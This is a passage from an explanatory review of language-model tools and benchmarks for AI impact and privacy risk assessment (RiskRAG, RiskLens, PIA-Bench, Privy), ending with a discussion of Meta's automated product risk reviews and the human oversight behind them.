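Two other early tools address the volume of output and the starting description. *Farsight* (2024) is for people building an application by prompting a language model. It shows them reports of past AI incidents that resemble their prompt, and a tree that runs from a summary of the prompt to possible uses, stakeholders, and then harms. The model adds new branches only where the user clicks, and users can edit any branch or add their own. A personnel officer could open the branch for applicants, type "carers", and ask for harms to that group alone. She would have far less to read than with a full matrix, but would see only the branches she chose to open.

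ExploreGen, which Herdel and colleagues introduced in 2024, handles an earlier step by listing possible uses of an AI technology and classifying each by the risk categories of the EU AI Act. This could help a city that knows what a product does but has not considered all the ways its departments might use it. ExploreGen does not list the harms each use could cause, so a person or another tool has to identify them.

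### Drafting from records of known risks

AHA! and AFRIA rely on what the model learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation first searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, then has the model write from them. This should reduce fabricated claims and lets a reader trace a claim to its source.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to draft the risk section of model cards, the short public descriptions that developers attach to AI models. A model card covers only one component of a deployment, but a city whose supplier built on a public model could use the card in its assessment. Of the roughly 450,000 existing cards that Rao and colleagues collected, only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had a risk section identical to another card's. They removed the duplicates, leaving 2,672 cards, and added 649 cases from the AI Incident Database,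 a public catalogue of harms and failures.

RiskRAG drafts a report in five steps:

1. It converts the description of the new model into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the cards and incidents whose numbers are most similar. The version in the user studies took the ten most similar cards.
2. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, rewrites the risks it finds there as short phrases that start with a verb, such as "violates fairness in recruitment by giving false positive results". It drops or adapts those that do not fit the new model.
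3. ExploreGen proposes likely uses. RiskRAG keeps the top four and links each risk to the uses in which it could arise.
4. It ranks a risk higher the more uses it is linked to, and gives extra priority to risks that came from real incidents.
5. It takes mitigations from the similar cards and attaches them to the risks they address.

Unlike AFRIA's, this ranking does at least vary. But it measures how widely a risk applies and whether someone has recorded a case of it, not how severe the harm would be. That puts the returning carer at a disadvantage. She never learns why the software rejected her, so she has no basis for a complaint, no journalist writes about her, and her case never reaches an incident database. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that a biased database would distort the ranking, and propose adding others. Databases that also depend on public reports would miss much the same cases.

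To check the content, Rao and colleagues compared the retrieved risks with those that developers had written on popular model cards. They calculated two ratios:

- Recall = matching risks ÷ all the risks on the developers' cards.
- Precision = matching risks ÷ all the risks that RiskRAG retrieved.

With ten similar cards, RiskRAG retrieved three quarters of the risks that developers had listed (recall 0.75), but four fifths of what it retrieved was not on their cards (precision 0.20). Rao and colleagues argue that the cards are incomplete, that many of the extra risks were relevant, and that a later step filters out some of the rest. Their inspection of ten models supports this, but it was not independent. The recall figure is also limited because it counts only risks that developers already knew to write down.

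### Who preferred the generated report

Rao and colleagues then tested the reports on users. In the first study, 50 developers, all of them men in the United States, wrote an email asking a manager to approve a language model for screening job applicants. Each developer used either the risk section of an ordinary model card or a RiskRAG report, and later saw the other. In the second study, developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for a media company, once with each kind of report.

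| Participants | Number | Preferred the RiskRAG report |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, hiring task | 50 | 74% |
| Developers, media task | 38 | 58% |
| Designers, media task | 40 | 63% |
| Media professionals, media task | 37 | 70% |

The 58% is about 22 of 38 people, a split that chance could easily produce. The preferences also reflect layout as well as content. RiskRAG presented its risks in a coloured grid, and several participants praised its look, while some who preferred the ordinary card said they liked plain text.

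The participants' written answers are more informative than their preferences. After reading RiskRAG reports, developers and designers explained their choice better and identified more risks, according to three evaluators. Media professionals also improved, but the change was not statistically significant. Developers and media professionals became less confident in their choice after reading either kind of report. Their confidence fell more with RiskRAG, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign of more careful thinking, but the difference between the reports was not statistically significant.

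The most important result for an impact assessment may be that developers in the hiring task rated RiskRAG only slightly higher than the ordinary card for relevance to the use in question (4.27 against 4.04 out of 5). This difference was not significant either. The report improved on the card mainly in the range of risks and the clarity of the mitigations. The city would still have to work out what those risks meant for its applicants.

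Retrieval did not stop GPT-4o from making mistakes. A report generated by RiskRAG listed the risk that one model could spread disinformation "by creating misleading or false images", but that model takes in images and produces text, so it cannot create images. The risk probably came from a similar model card or incident, and GPT-4o did not remove it. Stating each model's inputs and outputs more prominently in the prompt made such errors rarer. Rao and colleagues consider the remaining danger limited because developers are expected to correct the draft. But the danger is limited only if the person reading the draft knows what the model does and checks each line against that knowledge, and a personnel officer relying on a supplier's manual may not.

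Retrieval can also help find gaps in a document. Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying software compliance*, tested this on the technical documentation that the AI Act requires from developers of high-risk systems. In one method, ChatGPT read the document in large chunks, scored from 1 to 5 how well each chunk answered a legal question, and kept the highest score, so one overgenerous score could hide a gap. In the other, a tool called DoXpert first retrieved the paragraphs that seemed to answer the question and used ChatGPT only to paraphrase them. Three legal experts assessed the same documentation. DoXpert's scores correlated moderately with their judgements, while ChatGPT alone (versions 3.5 and 4) did poorly, especially on longer documents. A city could use a tool like DoXpert to find missing sections, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace a lawyer.

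### What newer tools have retested

AHA!, AFRIA and the ChatGPT tests used models that are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The tools published in 2026 mostly change how people work with the model and do not repeat the earlier measurements.

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool built into an online whiteboard where a team discusses a system. GPT-4.1 contributes one risk at a time, in fewer than ten words. The prompt requires detail about how the harm occurs, giving "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good example and "Creates bias in the system" as a bad one. Adding short risks one at a time lets the team discuss each properly, which would be hard with 800 paragraphs.

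Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, return to past incidents, this time 2,034 of them. GPT-4o describes the new product and every incident by the same eight features, such as the field of application and the type of output. A formula then scores how relevant each incident is:

relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 otherwise, and s is the similarity of their descriptions. The β values are weights learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The user sees the five highest-scoring incidents, each with a scenario for the new product, suggested mitigations, and editable ratings for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency.

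A language model rated RiskLens's recommendations above those of a generic baseline in 86.2% of pairwise comparisons. Tang and colleagues checked a sample against human judgement, but GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to fit the formula's weights. The figure therefore mostly measures agreement between language models about relevance.

The study with 21 users may matter more. The original eight features included the product's target users but not the other people it affects. In the city's case the users are recruiters, so the applicants would have had no feature of their own. As with the returning carer, people had to point out who was missing. After hearing from the participants, Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

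RiskLens deals with unreliable ratings by letting users overrule them. Its evaluation covers the choice of incidents and how people use the tool, but not whether the ratings are right. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) proposes a pilot method for testing language models on rights, but it does not rerun AFRIA, whose 58.2% for rights and uniform ratings remain results for GPT-3.5-turbo. Anyone could update those results, because Zhang and colleagues published their code and designed it so that users can substitute another model, though having a lawyer read the output would be slow.

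Current models would probably mislabel fewer rights, but they would not fix the likelihood ratings by themselves, because a model has no figure for how many of the city's applicants have career gaps unless someone supplies it. An AI agent, a model that can choose and use other software, could in principle fetch such figures from the city's records. *Towards automated data analysis* (2026) considers agents that would carry out a whole risk analysis in this way. It concludes that full autonomy is risky while models still produce made-up facts, and that a guided process under human supervision is preferable. It also raises a privacy problem, because the most advanced models usually run on another company's servers. To get a realistic likelihood for the harm to carers, the city might have to send that company its applicants' employment histories.

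## How good the assessments are, with and without a person

The tests of AHA! could not measure how many harms its lists left out. Two 2026 studies come closer to measuring this. One compares risks listed by language models alone with published assessments from US government agencies. In the other, people without privacy expertise use a language model, and experts grade the results. Both studies concern privacy impact assessments (PIAs), which are narrower than the assessment the city needs for its hiring software, but they test two of the same steps, identifying risks and choosing mitigations.

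### Testing models against published assessments

US federal agencies must carry out and publish a privacy impact assessment (PIA) for systems that collect personal information. *PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses these documents as an answer key. Zheng and colleagues collected 499 of them from five agencies, covering systems for everything from farm loans and food assistance to payroll.

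The researchers could use only documents that separated the description of the system from the analysis of its risks, because a model that saw the analysis could copy it. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, sorted the documents and found 73 that qualified. None of the 200 from the Department of Health and Human Services did. The Department of Agriculture wrote 45 of the 73 and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote 25, so the results mostly reflect how two agencies write.

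GPT-5.4 then marked 451 passages in which an agency stated a risk and 831 in which it stated a mitigation. To check this step, people independently annotated parts of three documents. The model had found 96% of the passages they marked and had added none that they rejected.

Five other models took the test. Each received the agency's description of a system, including its purpose, the information it holds, who receives that information and how long the agency keeps it. The model listed up to ten risks and up to ten mitigations, most important first. Four of the five were small open models, which an organisation can run on its own computers without sending data to another company. The fifth was GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4. Each model did the task with a direct request and with a prompt that led it through five steps of reasoning, and repeated both three times.

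Finally, GPT-5.5 acted as the judge. It compared each list with the agency's own and paired the items that named the same specific issue.

### Precision, recall and F1

Zheng and colleagues scored each list by precision and recall, as Rao and colleagues did for RiskRAG, and combined the two into a single figure, F1. Suppose a PIA of the city's hiring software documents six risks. A model generates ten, and the judge finds three pairs. The scores are:

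- Precision = paired risks ÷ generated risks = 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30.
- Recall = paired risks ÷ documented risks = 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.375.

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A model that named one documented risk and nothing else would have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.17. The simple average of the two is 0.58, but the F1 is only 0.29.

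The judge may use each item in only one match, so a model can't raise its score by repeating a risk. Without this rule, if two of the ten generated risks were "hackers could steal applications" and "applications could leak in a cyberattack", the judge could match both to the same documented risk. Four of the ten generated risks would then match three of the six documented ones, which would raise precision to 0.40 and F1 to 0.44.

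The table gives the results with the step-by-step prompt. For the last row, Zheng and colleagues scored each document against the agency's analysis of a different, randomly chosen system.

| Model | Precision, risks | Recall, risks | F1, risks | F1, mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
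| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Another system's assessment | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

GPT-5.4-mini had the best F1, at 0.397 for risks and 0.423 for mitigations. The documents contain about six risks on average, so a recall of 0.42 means the model typically found two or three of them.

The last row shows the floor, which Zheng and colleagues give as 0.187 for risks (0.184 in one of their tables) and 0.193 for mitigations. An agency that submitted the assessment of the wrong system would therefore get nearly half of the best model's score. Some overlap is legitimate, since almost any system that holds personal data can be hacked. But a model can also get part of its score from statements that would fit any system.

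F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit an impact assessment, where a missing risk is harder to catch than an irrelevant one. If recall matters most, Llama-3.1-8B did better than GPT-5.4-mini, although about two thirds of the risks it listed matched none that the agencies had documented. Over half of the risks Qwen2.5-14B listed did match, which would make its list easier to check, but it missed nearly three quarters of the documented risks.

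Neither a larger model nor step-by-step prompting reliably solved the problem. The step-by-step prompt changed the F1 score for risks by between −0.004 and +0.077, depending on the model. The larger Qwen model scored 0.100 higher than the smaller one with the direct prompt, but only 0.028 higher with the step-by-step prompt.

The models scored at least as well on mitigations as on risks. Zheng and colleagues suggest that standard controls such as encryption recur across PIAs, while risks depend more on how a particular system works. A generated draft could therefore list reasonable safeguards for the city's hiring software but omit the risks specific to it.

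### Which risks the models missed

Zheng and colleagues looked at 181 documented risks that each fitted a single topic to find out what kinds of risk the models missed. The most common topic was security compromise and unauthorised access, and the models missed those risks 30.5% of the time. They missed 91.2% of the risks about barriers to access, correction, challenge or redress.

A model's assessment for the city would probably include the risk that someone could steal the returning carer's application. It would seldom include the problems that matter more to her, which are that she cannot see the data behind her score, correct a mistake in it or challenge the rejection. AFRIA's results were also much worse for rights than for harms.

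The design of the test may explain part of the gap. Zheng and colleagues sorted each agency's description into eight categories, none of which covers how people can see or correct their own records, so some of the relevant text may never have reached the models. The prompt also required the models to quote a passage from the description as evidence for every risk. A missing complaints procedure is hard to prove that way, because the description may contain no sentence about it.

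The city could have the same problem. A supplier's manual describes what the software does, but it won't mention appeals the city has failed to set up. An official could add "rejected applicants receive no explanation and cannot appeal" to the description, but to write that she would already have to have found the risk herself.

The 91.2% also pools all five models and both prompts, so it does not tell us how often GPT-5.4-mini missed these risks.

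### Why the scores are hard to interpret

The agencies' documents are an imperfect answer key, because the judge counts it as a mistake when a model lists a real risk that the agency overlooked. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) gives a reason to expect such omissions. It reports the view, drawn from 24 interviews with professionals, that Europe's DPIAs focus on risks to the organisation rather than to the people whose data it holds. If American agencies do the same, a model might lose points for mentioning the returning carer.

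When an agency's documents are incomplete, low precision is easier to excuse than low recall, because the extra risks the model lists may be real ones the agency forgot. Incomplete documents don't explain why the model missed risks that the agency did record.

It is also unclear what score a competent person would get, because Zheng and colleagues did not have a second expert assess the same systems. That expert would not score 1.0 either. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) measured agreement between people rating incidents in which AI had caused harm. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the average was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots. Part of a gap between a model and an agency may therefore be the kind of disagreement two privacy officers would have.

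The judging is also uncertain. The judge, GPT-5.5, had instructions to be strict and not to pair two items when in doubt, which probably lowered the scores. Zheng and colleagues checked the extraction of passages against human work, but they report no such check of the pairing.

Other studies suggest that model judges do better on narrow questions than on overall quality. In the incident study, a language model agreed with the human raters at least as well as they agreed with one another, though there were only a handful of raters. *LitReview Arena* (2026) had a model grade literature reviews. The model's scores for whether a draft covered the expected papers correlated moderately with experts' scores (0.552, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But on overall usefulness, experts ranked the human-written drafts first, while the model put them far below drafts by GPT-5.2.

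*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found a similar result in legal work, using GPT-4o to mark answers that language models had written for a Polish legal examination. GPT-4o gave every answer a higher mark than the human examiners did and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses they found. Deciding whether two sentences describe the same privacy risk is closer to the narrow tasks, so PIA-Bench's scores are more credible than a general grade from a model would be. But the city should be wary of asking a second model whether its draft assessment is good, because the model might well rate it as good even if it isn't.

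### Would a stronger model do better?

Results from the small models in PIA-Bench are weak evidence of what the largest current models can do. A stronger model would probably find more risks, but research in related fields suggests it might still rate them inaccurately.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine frontier models on 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry. The models had to describe what could go wrong when a vehicle function failed, then assign the risk class required by the industry's safety standard. Their descriptions were often plausible but tended to leave out critical details of the driving situation. They classified risk poorly, and the best F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 0.261. In rating the hazards, the models misjudged controllability, meaning how far the people involved could still avoid the harm.

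AFRIA had the same combination of readable descriptions of harms and unusable ratings, even though cars and job applications are very different subjects. An official who finds the description of a harm convincing should not assume that the rating beside it is equally good.

Models have done better at estimating quantities that someone else has defined. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) broke a ransomware attack into risk factors, then collected estimates from human experts and from language models acting as experts. The models' probability estimates differed from the experts' by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. This suggests that the city could ask a model, for example, what share of applicants with a career gap will fall below the cut-off, rather than whether the risk is high. The city would still have to give the model the facts.

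The human experts thought risk would rise steadily as the AI involved became able to do harder tasks, but the models' estimates did not always rise. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) also found a systematic difference between experts' and models' ratings of cybersecurity risks, though the difference was smaller for external threats, such as those from third parties.

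Experts who read a whole generated assessment have been harder to satisfy. For *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), researchers interviewed 12 safety and security specialists about an assessment that a Llama model had written for forestry machinery. Six said they would not trust it because it had errors, inconsistencies and omissions. For example, its list of things to protect mixed up the system's functions, uses and physical parts. A specialist notices this kind of confusion quickly, but a personnel officer might mistake it for technical language.

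### Whether the same case gets the same answer

Unlike the Canadian questionnaire, a language model may give a different result each time for the same case. An official could rerun the model until its list of risks leaves out an awkward one.

There is little direct evidence on how much the lists vary. Zheng and colleagues averaged their scores over three runs but did not report the spread, and they name consistency as future work. Their miss rates provide some indirect evidence. Each documented risk could have appeared in 30 lists, produced by running five models three times on each of two prompts. Risks about redress had a miss rate of 91.2%, so on average each appeared in fewer than three of the 30 lists. An official who ran one model once would probably not see a given redress risk. Combining many lists might help, unless the models found a few of these risks often and the others never.

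Automated tools also disagree with one another. *PriMod4AI* (2026) compares several automated methods for finding privacy threats and shows that they flagged different threats in the same data flows. The paper does not treat this as proof that any method is better. Without a reliable list of the actual threats to check against, the disagreement shows only that at least one method's list is wrong or incomplete.

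Fixed rules do not remove the problem when each supplier writes its own. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 online tools that tell organisations what the Act requires of them. Ten did not use AI. They ran six scenarios, including software that screens CVs, through eight of the questionnaire-based tools and analysed the 48 reports. The shortcomings they found included inconsistent and irreproducible results.

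Many of the reports gave a risk level without establishing the user's role under the Act. That would matter to the city because a deployer has different duties from the company that developed the software. The tools also covered the FRIA less consistently than risk classification. The city could therefore learn correctly that its software is high-risk but never learn that it has to complete a FRIA. Tao and colleagues warn of a "false sense of compliance".

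Agreement among simulated experts can also mislead. In the ransomware study, their estimates varied less than the human experts' estimates. The simulated experts may have agreed for good reasons, or they may have been less diverse. If the city asked one model to play a lawyer, a recruiter and a carer, and all three approved the software, the city would not have three independent opinions.

### Giving the model to a person

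Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRIVY*, measured whether assisted drafting produces better assessments than people write without a model.

Privy is a tool for people who build AI products but are not privacy experts. The user describes the product, imagines intended and unintended uses, and works out what the AI must be able to do and what data it needs. They then pick the most important risks from a list of twelve types, such as surveillance or careless storage, and plan mitigations.

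Lee and colleagues made two versions with the same steps. One is a worksheet in an online document, and the other is a web application with suggestions from GPT-4.1. The model can draft an example of each of the twelve types of risk for the product, but users must rate a suggested risk for relevance and severity before including it. For mitigations, it generates questions instead of answers, such as how the product's users could limit or delete the data collected about them.

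Twenty-four practitioners took part, including engineers, designers and researchers. Twelve used the version with the model and twelve used the template. Each assessed either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a social media feature that selects the audience for a post. They had 25 minutes to describe three risks and 15 minutes to plan mitigations.

Thirteen privacy experts then graded the reports without knowing which version had produced them. They rated their agreement with statements about each report from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). At least two experts graded each report.

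| What the experts rated | With the model | With the template |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could have a severe impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan addresses the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is a good starting point for the team | 4.69 | 3.42 |
| The plan is specific to the product | 4.96 | 3.46 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

All these differences are statistically significant, and each is about one point or more. For the mitigation plans, the difference of about one point raised the average from just below the middle of the scale to mild approval. The experts also found that the risk descriptions written with the model were clearer and more often correctly classified.

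Specificity improved the most, by 1.5 points. Its grades also varied much less with the model than without it (standard deviations of 0.82 and 1.70), which suggests that GPT-4.1 helped most by preventing very vague plans. This would be useful to the city, given ECNL's complaint that weak assessments rely on general measures such as staff training.

But the comparison does not fully isolate the model's effect, because one group used an interactive application and the other a document. The groups were also small, and the participants assessed products that were not their own. A team with a launch deadline might be less willing to write down a serious risk. One participant told Lee and colleagues that developers would keep such reports from their leadership to avoid getting into trouble over what they had missed.

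### What people did with the suggestions

Lee and colleagues do not report how often participants accepted or overrode the model's suggestions. In the recordings and interviews, participants often put the model's text into their assessments, sometimes unchanged and sometimes with additions. One took a suggested risk and explained that it would arise if the product saved screenshots on an unprotected server. Another rejected the suggestion to obtain consent because they considered it too basic to count as a safeguard.

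Some participants went beyond the model's suggestions. After reading the suggested uses of the audience feature, one thought of a user who excludes a group from a post but forgets that other people could pass it on. The city would want similar contributions from its personnel officer, who might read a suggestion about older applicants and think of carers.

Participants also worried about relying on the model too much. Two said they tried to settle their own ideas before consulting its suggestions, because they did not want it to steer them. A third expected less experienced colleagues to glance at a suggestion, decide it looked good and accept it. The same participant found it hard to keep as many as twelve suggested risks in mind at once.

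Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to quality. Across both versions, they considered their mitigations effective for 56 of the 72 risks, or 78%. The experts' average rating of the mitigations' effectiveness was 3.86, slightly below "slightly agree". Participants also did not find the version with the model significantly more useful or easier to use, although it led to clearly better reports. If the city asked staff which drafting tool they liked and chose on that basis, it could easily miss a difference of this size.

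A model's text can also prompt people to think more for themselves. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed staff at a technology organisation who saw responsible-AI work as paperwork. One team filled in its assessment templates after the fact, only to show clients that it had complied. Nahar and colleagues then had language models write stories about surprising and severe harms. In one story, maintenance software delays repairs to a building's accessible lift because few people use it, until the lift traps a disabled employee for hours.

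In a study with 29 practitioners, those who read vivid stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary generated stories, and found five times as many new categories of harm. These results measure effort and range, but not whether the harms were realistic or whether anyone spotted a flaw in a story. Also, 99% of the vivid stories counted as severe, compared with 68% of the ordinary ones, and people who have just read several stories about disasters might rate everything as severe, as AFRIA did.

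### Why the two results are compatible

Zheng and colleagues conclude that current models are not yet suitable for automating formal PIAs, while Lee and colleagues conclude that a model helps people write better ones. Both can be right because the studies set different standards. PIA-Bench compares models with the published work of government agencies, and the Privy study compares non-experts who had a model with non-experts who had a worksheet. A model can fall well short of an agency's work and still provide privacy knowledge that a product designer lacks.

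The city's official can also improve the result by choosing among the suggestions. With a precision of 0.44, about four risks on a list of ten match the agency's document. If she needs only three for her report and can tell the good suggestions from the others, she could take all three from those four. Experts would then grade three sound risks, even though the full list had an F1 of only 0.40.

The grading also differed. PIA-Bench lowers a model's score for every documented risk it misses. The experts in the Privy study mostly rated what participants wrote, and participants had to describe only three risks. A report could get high marks for three relevant, severe and clearly written risks even if it left out a more important one.

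Lee and colleagues provide one small check on this, because they also asked the experts to choose the three most important types of risk. For the meeting assistant, four of seven experts chose "exclusion", the failure to give people notice of how their data is used or control over it. This is the type closest to the redress risks that models missed in PIA-Bench. Exclusion appeared twice in the reports written with the model and never in those written with the template. For the audience feature, the template group mentioned it twice, and neither the model group nor the experts mentioned it. Lee and colleagues advise caution about these counts because the sample is small.

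### Whether anyone would notice a mistake

Neither study shows what people do when a suggestion is wrong or missing. PIA-Bench involved no reviewers. The Privy study had no group where the model wrote the assessment alone, so its ratings cannot show whether participants improved the suggestions or passed them on unchanged. Someone who accepted three good suggestions without reading them would have received the same grade as someone who weighed all twelve and chose the same three. Lee and colleagues also did not plant false suggestions (seeded errors) to see how many ended up in the reports.

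A more accurate model could make this problem worse. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice in medicine, notes that high accuracy can increase the risk that people accept the remaining errors without noticing them. It also includes the comparison that the Privy study lacks. It evaluates AI systems alone and, in a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians, tests doctors with and without AI help on consultation cases.

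An equivalent study of impact assessments could have the same hiring software assessed by a model, by personnel officers, and by personnel officers using the model. The researchers would remove one important group, such as returning carers, from the model's suggestions and count how many officers added it back. If officers with the model missed the group more often than officers without it, the model would have made that part of the assessment worse, even if experts rated the finished reports higher.

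## Automatic clearance of product risk reviews at Meta

In the Privy study, a person chose which of the model's suggestions went into each assessment, but under automatic clearance most cases never reach such a person. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, reviews new products and features for risks before release, and in 2025 it began automating most of these reviews. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes the new process using internal company documents. Meta disputes parts of this account.

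### From the questionnaire to the launch

Under the earlier process, people carried out almost all the reviews. Before a product team could release an update to billions of users, it needed approval from Meta's risk assessors, whose job was to think about how the change could go wrong.

The new process usually has four steps:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. It receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements for dealing with them.
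3. It meets the requirements and verifies this itself.
4. It launches the product.

People still review some projects, such as those with new risks or those where the team wants more feedback. But manual review is no longer the default, and according to Allyn and Bond, the product team decides whether it happens.

Suppose a team wants to show users which of their friends are nearby. It answers in the questionnaire that the feature uses location data Meta already holds and is not aimed at children. The instant decision requires a notice to users, an off switch and the deletion of old locations. The team builds all three, confirms this, and launches the feature. Under the earlier process, a reviewer might have asked whether the feature could reveal a woman's location to a violent former partner who is still on her friends list. Now someone on the product team has to identify that risk, unless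 the people who wrote the questionnaire already did.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, doubts that product teams will do this reliably. He told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy, and that Meta evaluates them on how fast they launch products. He said some past self-assessments of this kind became box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. The official who fills in the Canadian questionnaire has a similar conflict of interest, but her department must bring in an outside expert for a Level III system.

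### What Meta disputes

Allyn and Bond reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and "integrity", a category that includes violent content and falsehoods. Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed.

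"AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," Rob Sherman, the company's deputy chief privacy officer, said in a conversation hosted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He confirmed that Meta uses a questionnaire and gives an instant decision, but said the company had looked at its past decisions, worked out which parts it could write down in advance, and had a system apply them. He gave the example of a set of human-written rules for deleting data. Issues that the system flags or that its rules do not cover go to a person.

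Sherman is right that people control the process in that they write the rules. But when the system applies those rules to the nearby-friends feature and no reviewer sees the result, nobody outside the product team has judged that feature. If a language model reads the questionnaire answers and chooses which rules apply, it also makes a large part of the risk decision, unlike a system such as the Canadian tool, where each answer triggers a fixed rule.

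In March 2026, Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that the system fills in documents, finds the legal requirements that apply, and scans proposals and code for problems before testing begins. In most cases, he wrote, AI does "a first pass" while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and serious cases. But he also wrote that Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

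Many of these statements are compatible, but outsiders lack the figures to test them.

| Claim | Does it fit the other accounts? | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Meta would automate up to 90% of assessments (Allyn and Bond) | Yes, if about nine in ten reviews concern low-risk changes | The definition of "low-risk" and the number of reviews on each route |
| Meta automates only low-risk decisions (Meta) | Yes, even for youth risk, since a new button colour in a teenager's account is a minor change | A sample of cleared youth and AI projects |
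| Product teams decide whether to have a manual review (Allyn and Bond) | Partly, because Sherman says that the system also sends cases to people | Whether a team can avoid or overrule a referral |
| Experts double-check the first pass (Protti) | Yes, if they check a sample; no, if they check every case | The share of cases checked and the override rate |
| AI produces "dramatically better outcomes" (Protti) | No, former staff expect worse ones | Error rates before and after the change |

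The claim about double-checking matters most. If an expert checks every first pass, the system only assists human review, and the main danger is that the expert will rubber-stamp its output. If experts check only a sample, most products launch after automatic clearance alone. Protti's remark about manual work as a fallback suggests that experts check only a sample, as does the volume of reviews, which he puts at tens of thousands a year.

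Meta has also reduced the number of people who could do the checking. In October 2025 it laid off more than 100 privacy and risk staff, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, though *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) gives no number. The affected staff included product risk programme managers, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. In a leaked memo, Protti told employees that a more consistent and automated process had made compliance more accurate and that "we don't need as many roles in some areas". Radical Compliance notes that the quoted passages mention automation but not AI, and that Meta had hired heavily in earlier years. The cuts therefore don't prove that AI replaced the reviewers, but they make it harder for Meta to return to manual review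 if the automated process misses too much.

### Would people have caught more?

Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that they expected the change to cause harm. A former executive said that faster launches with less scrutiny and opposition would raise the risks. Another former employee called the change almost self-defeating, because outsiders who scrutinize Meta's launches regularly find problems the company should have taken more seriously. These people know the process, but some of them did the work that Meta was automating, and they made their predictions before the system had much of a record.

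The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, objects to using AI for these reviews. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, argue that AI replicates patterns, so it can't identify new risks and would copy the approval threshold of a company that has often released harmful products. They add that a reviewer has to understand a product's social setting as well as its code. For example, Facebook let advertisers choose which racial groups would see housing advertisements, and a review should have considered the discrimination that could follow.

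The claim about new risks is too strong for AI in general, since AHA! listed harms that professionals thought they would have missed. The point about past approvals is more persuasive, and it applies even if Sherman's description is accurate. Whether Meta trains a model on its old decisions or has people turn those decisions into rules, the system repeats earlier reviewers' judgments about what is acceptable.

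Meta's earlier human reviewers may be a poor standard for judging automated review. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite an internal policy that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it, along with the company's chief ethicist. More human review would not have helped if the reviewers accepted the policy or could not stop it.

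Software may be better than people at finding some faults. Meta promised parents that children using its Messenger Kids app could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved. US regulators later alleged that coding errors had let some children join group chats and video calls with unapproved contacts. A program that scanned or tested the code would have had a better chance of catching those errors than a reviewer who read a description of the app, because the description would have included the right safeguard.

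Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automated flagging could reduce duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, because "humans can only do so much in a period of time". But she also wants people to check the systems. Her argument supports using software to find risks but doesn't extend to letting it close cases.

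### What the Federal Trade Commission requires

The *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, governs Meta's privacy reviews, and the company is not allowed to abolish them. The FTC had settled a privacy case with Meta, then called Facebook, in 2012. The company later agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement, according to an FTC fact sheet.

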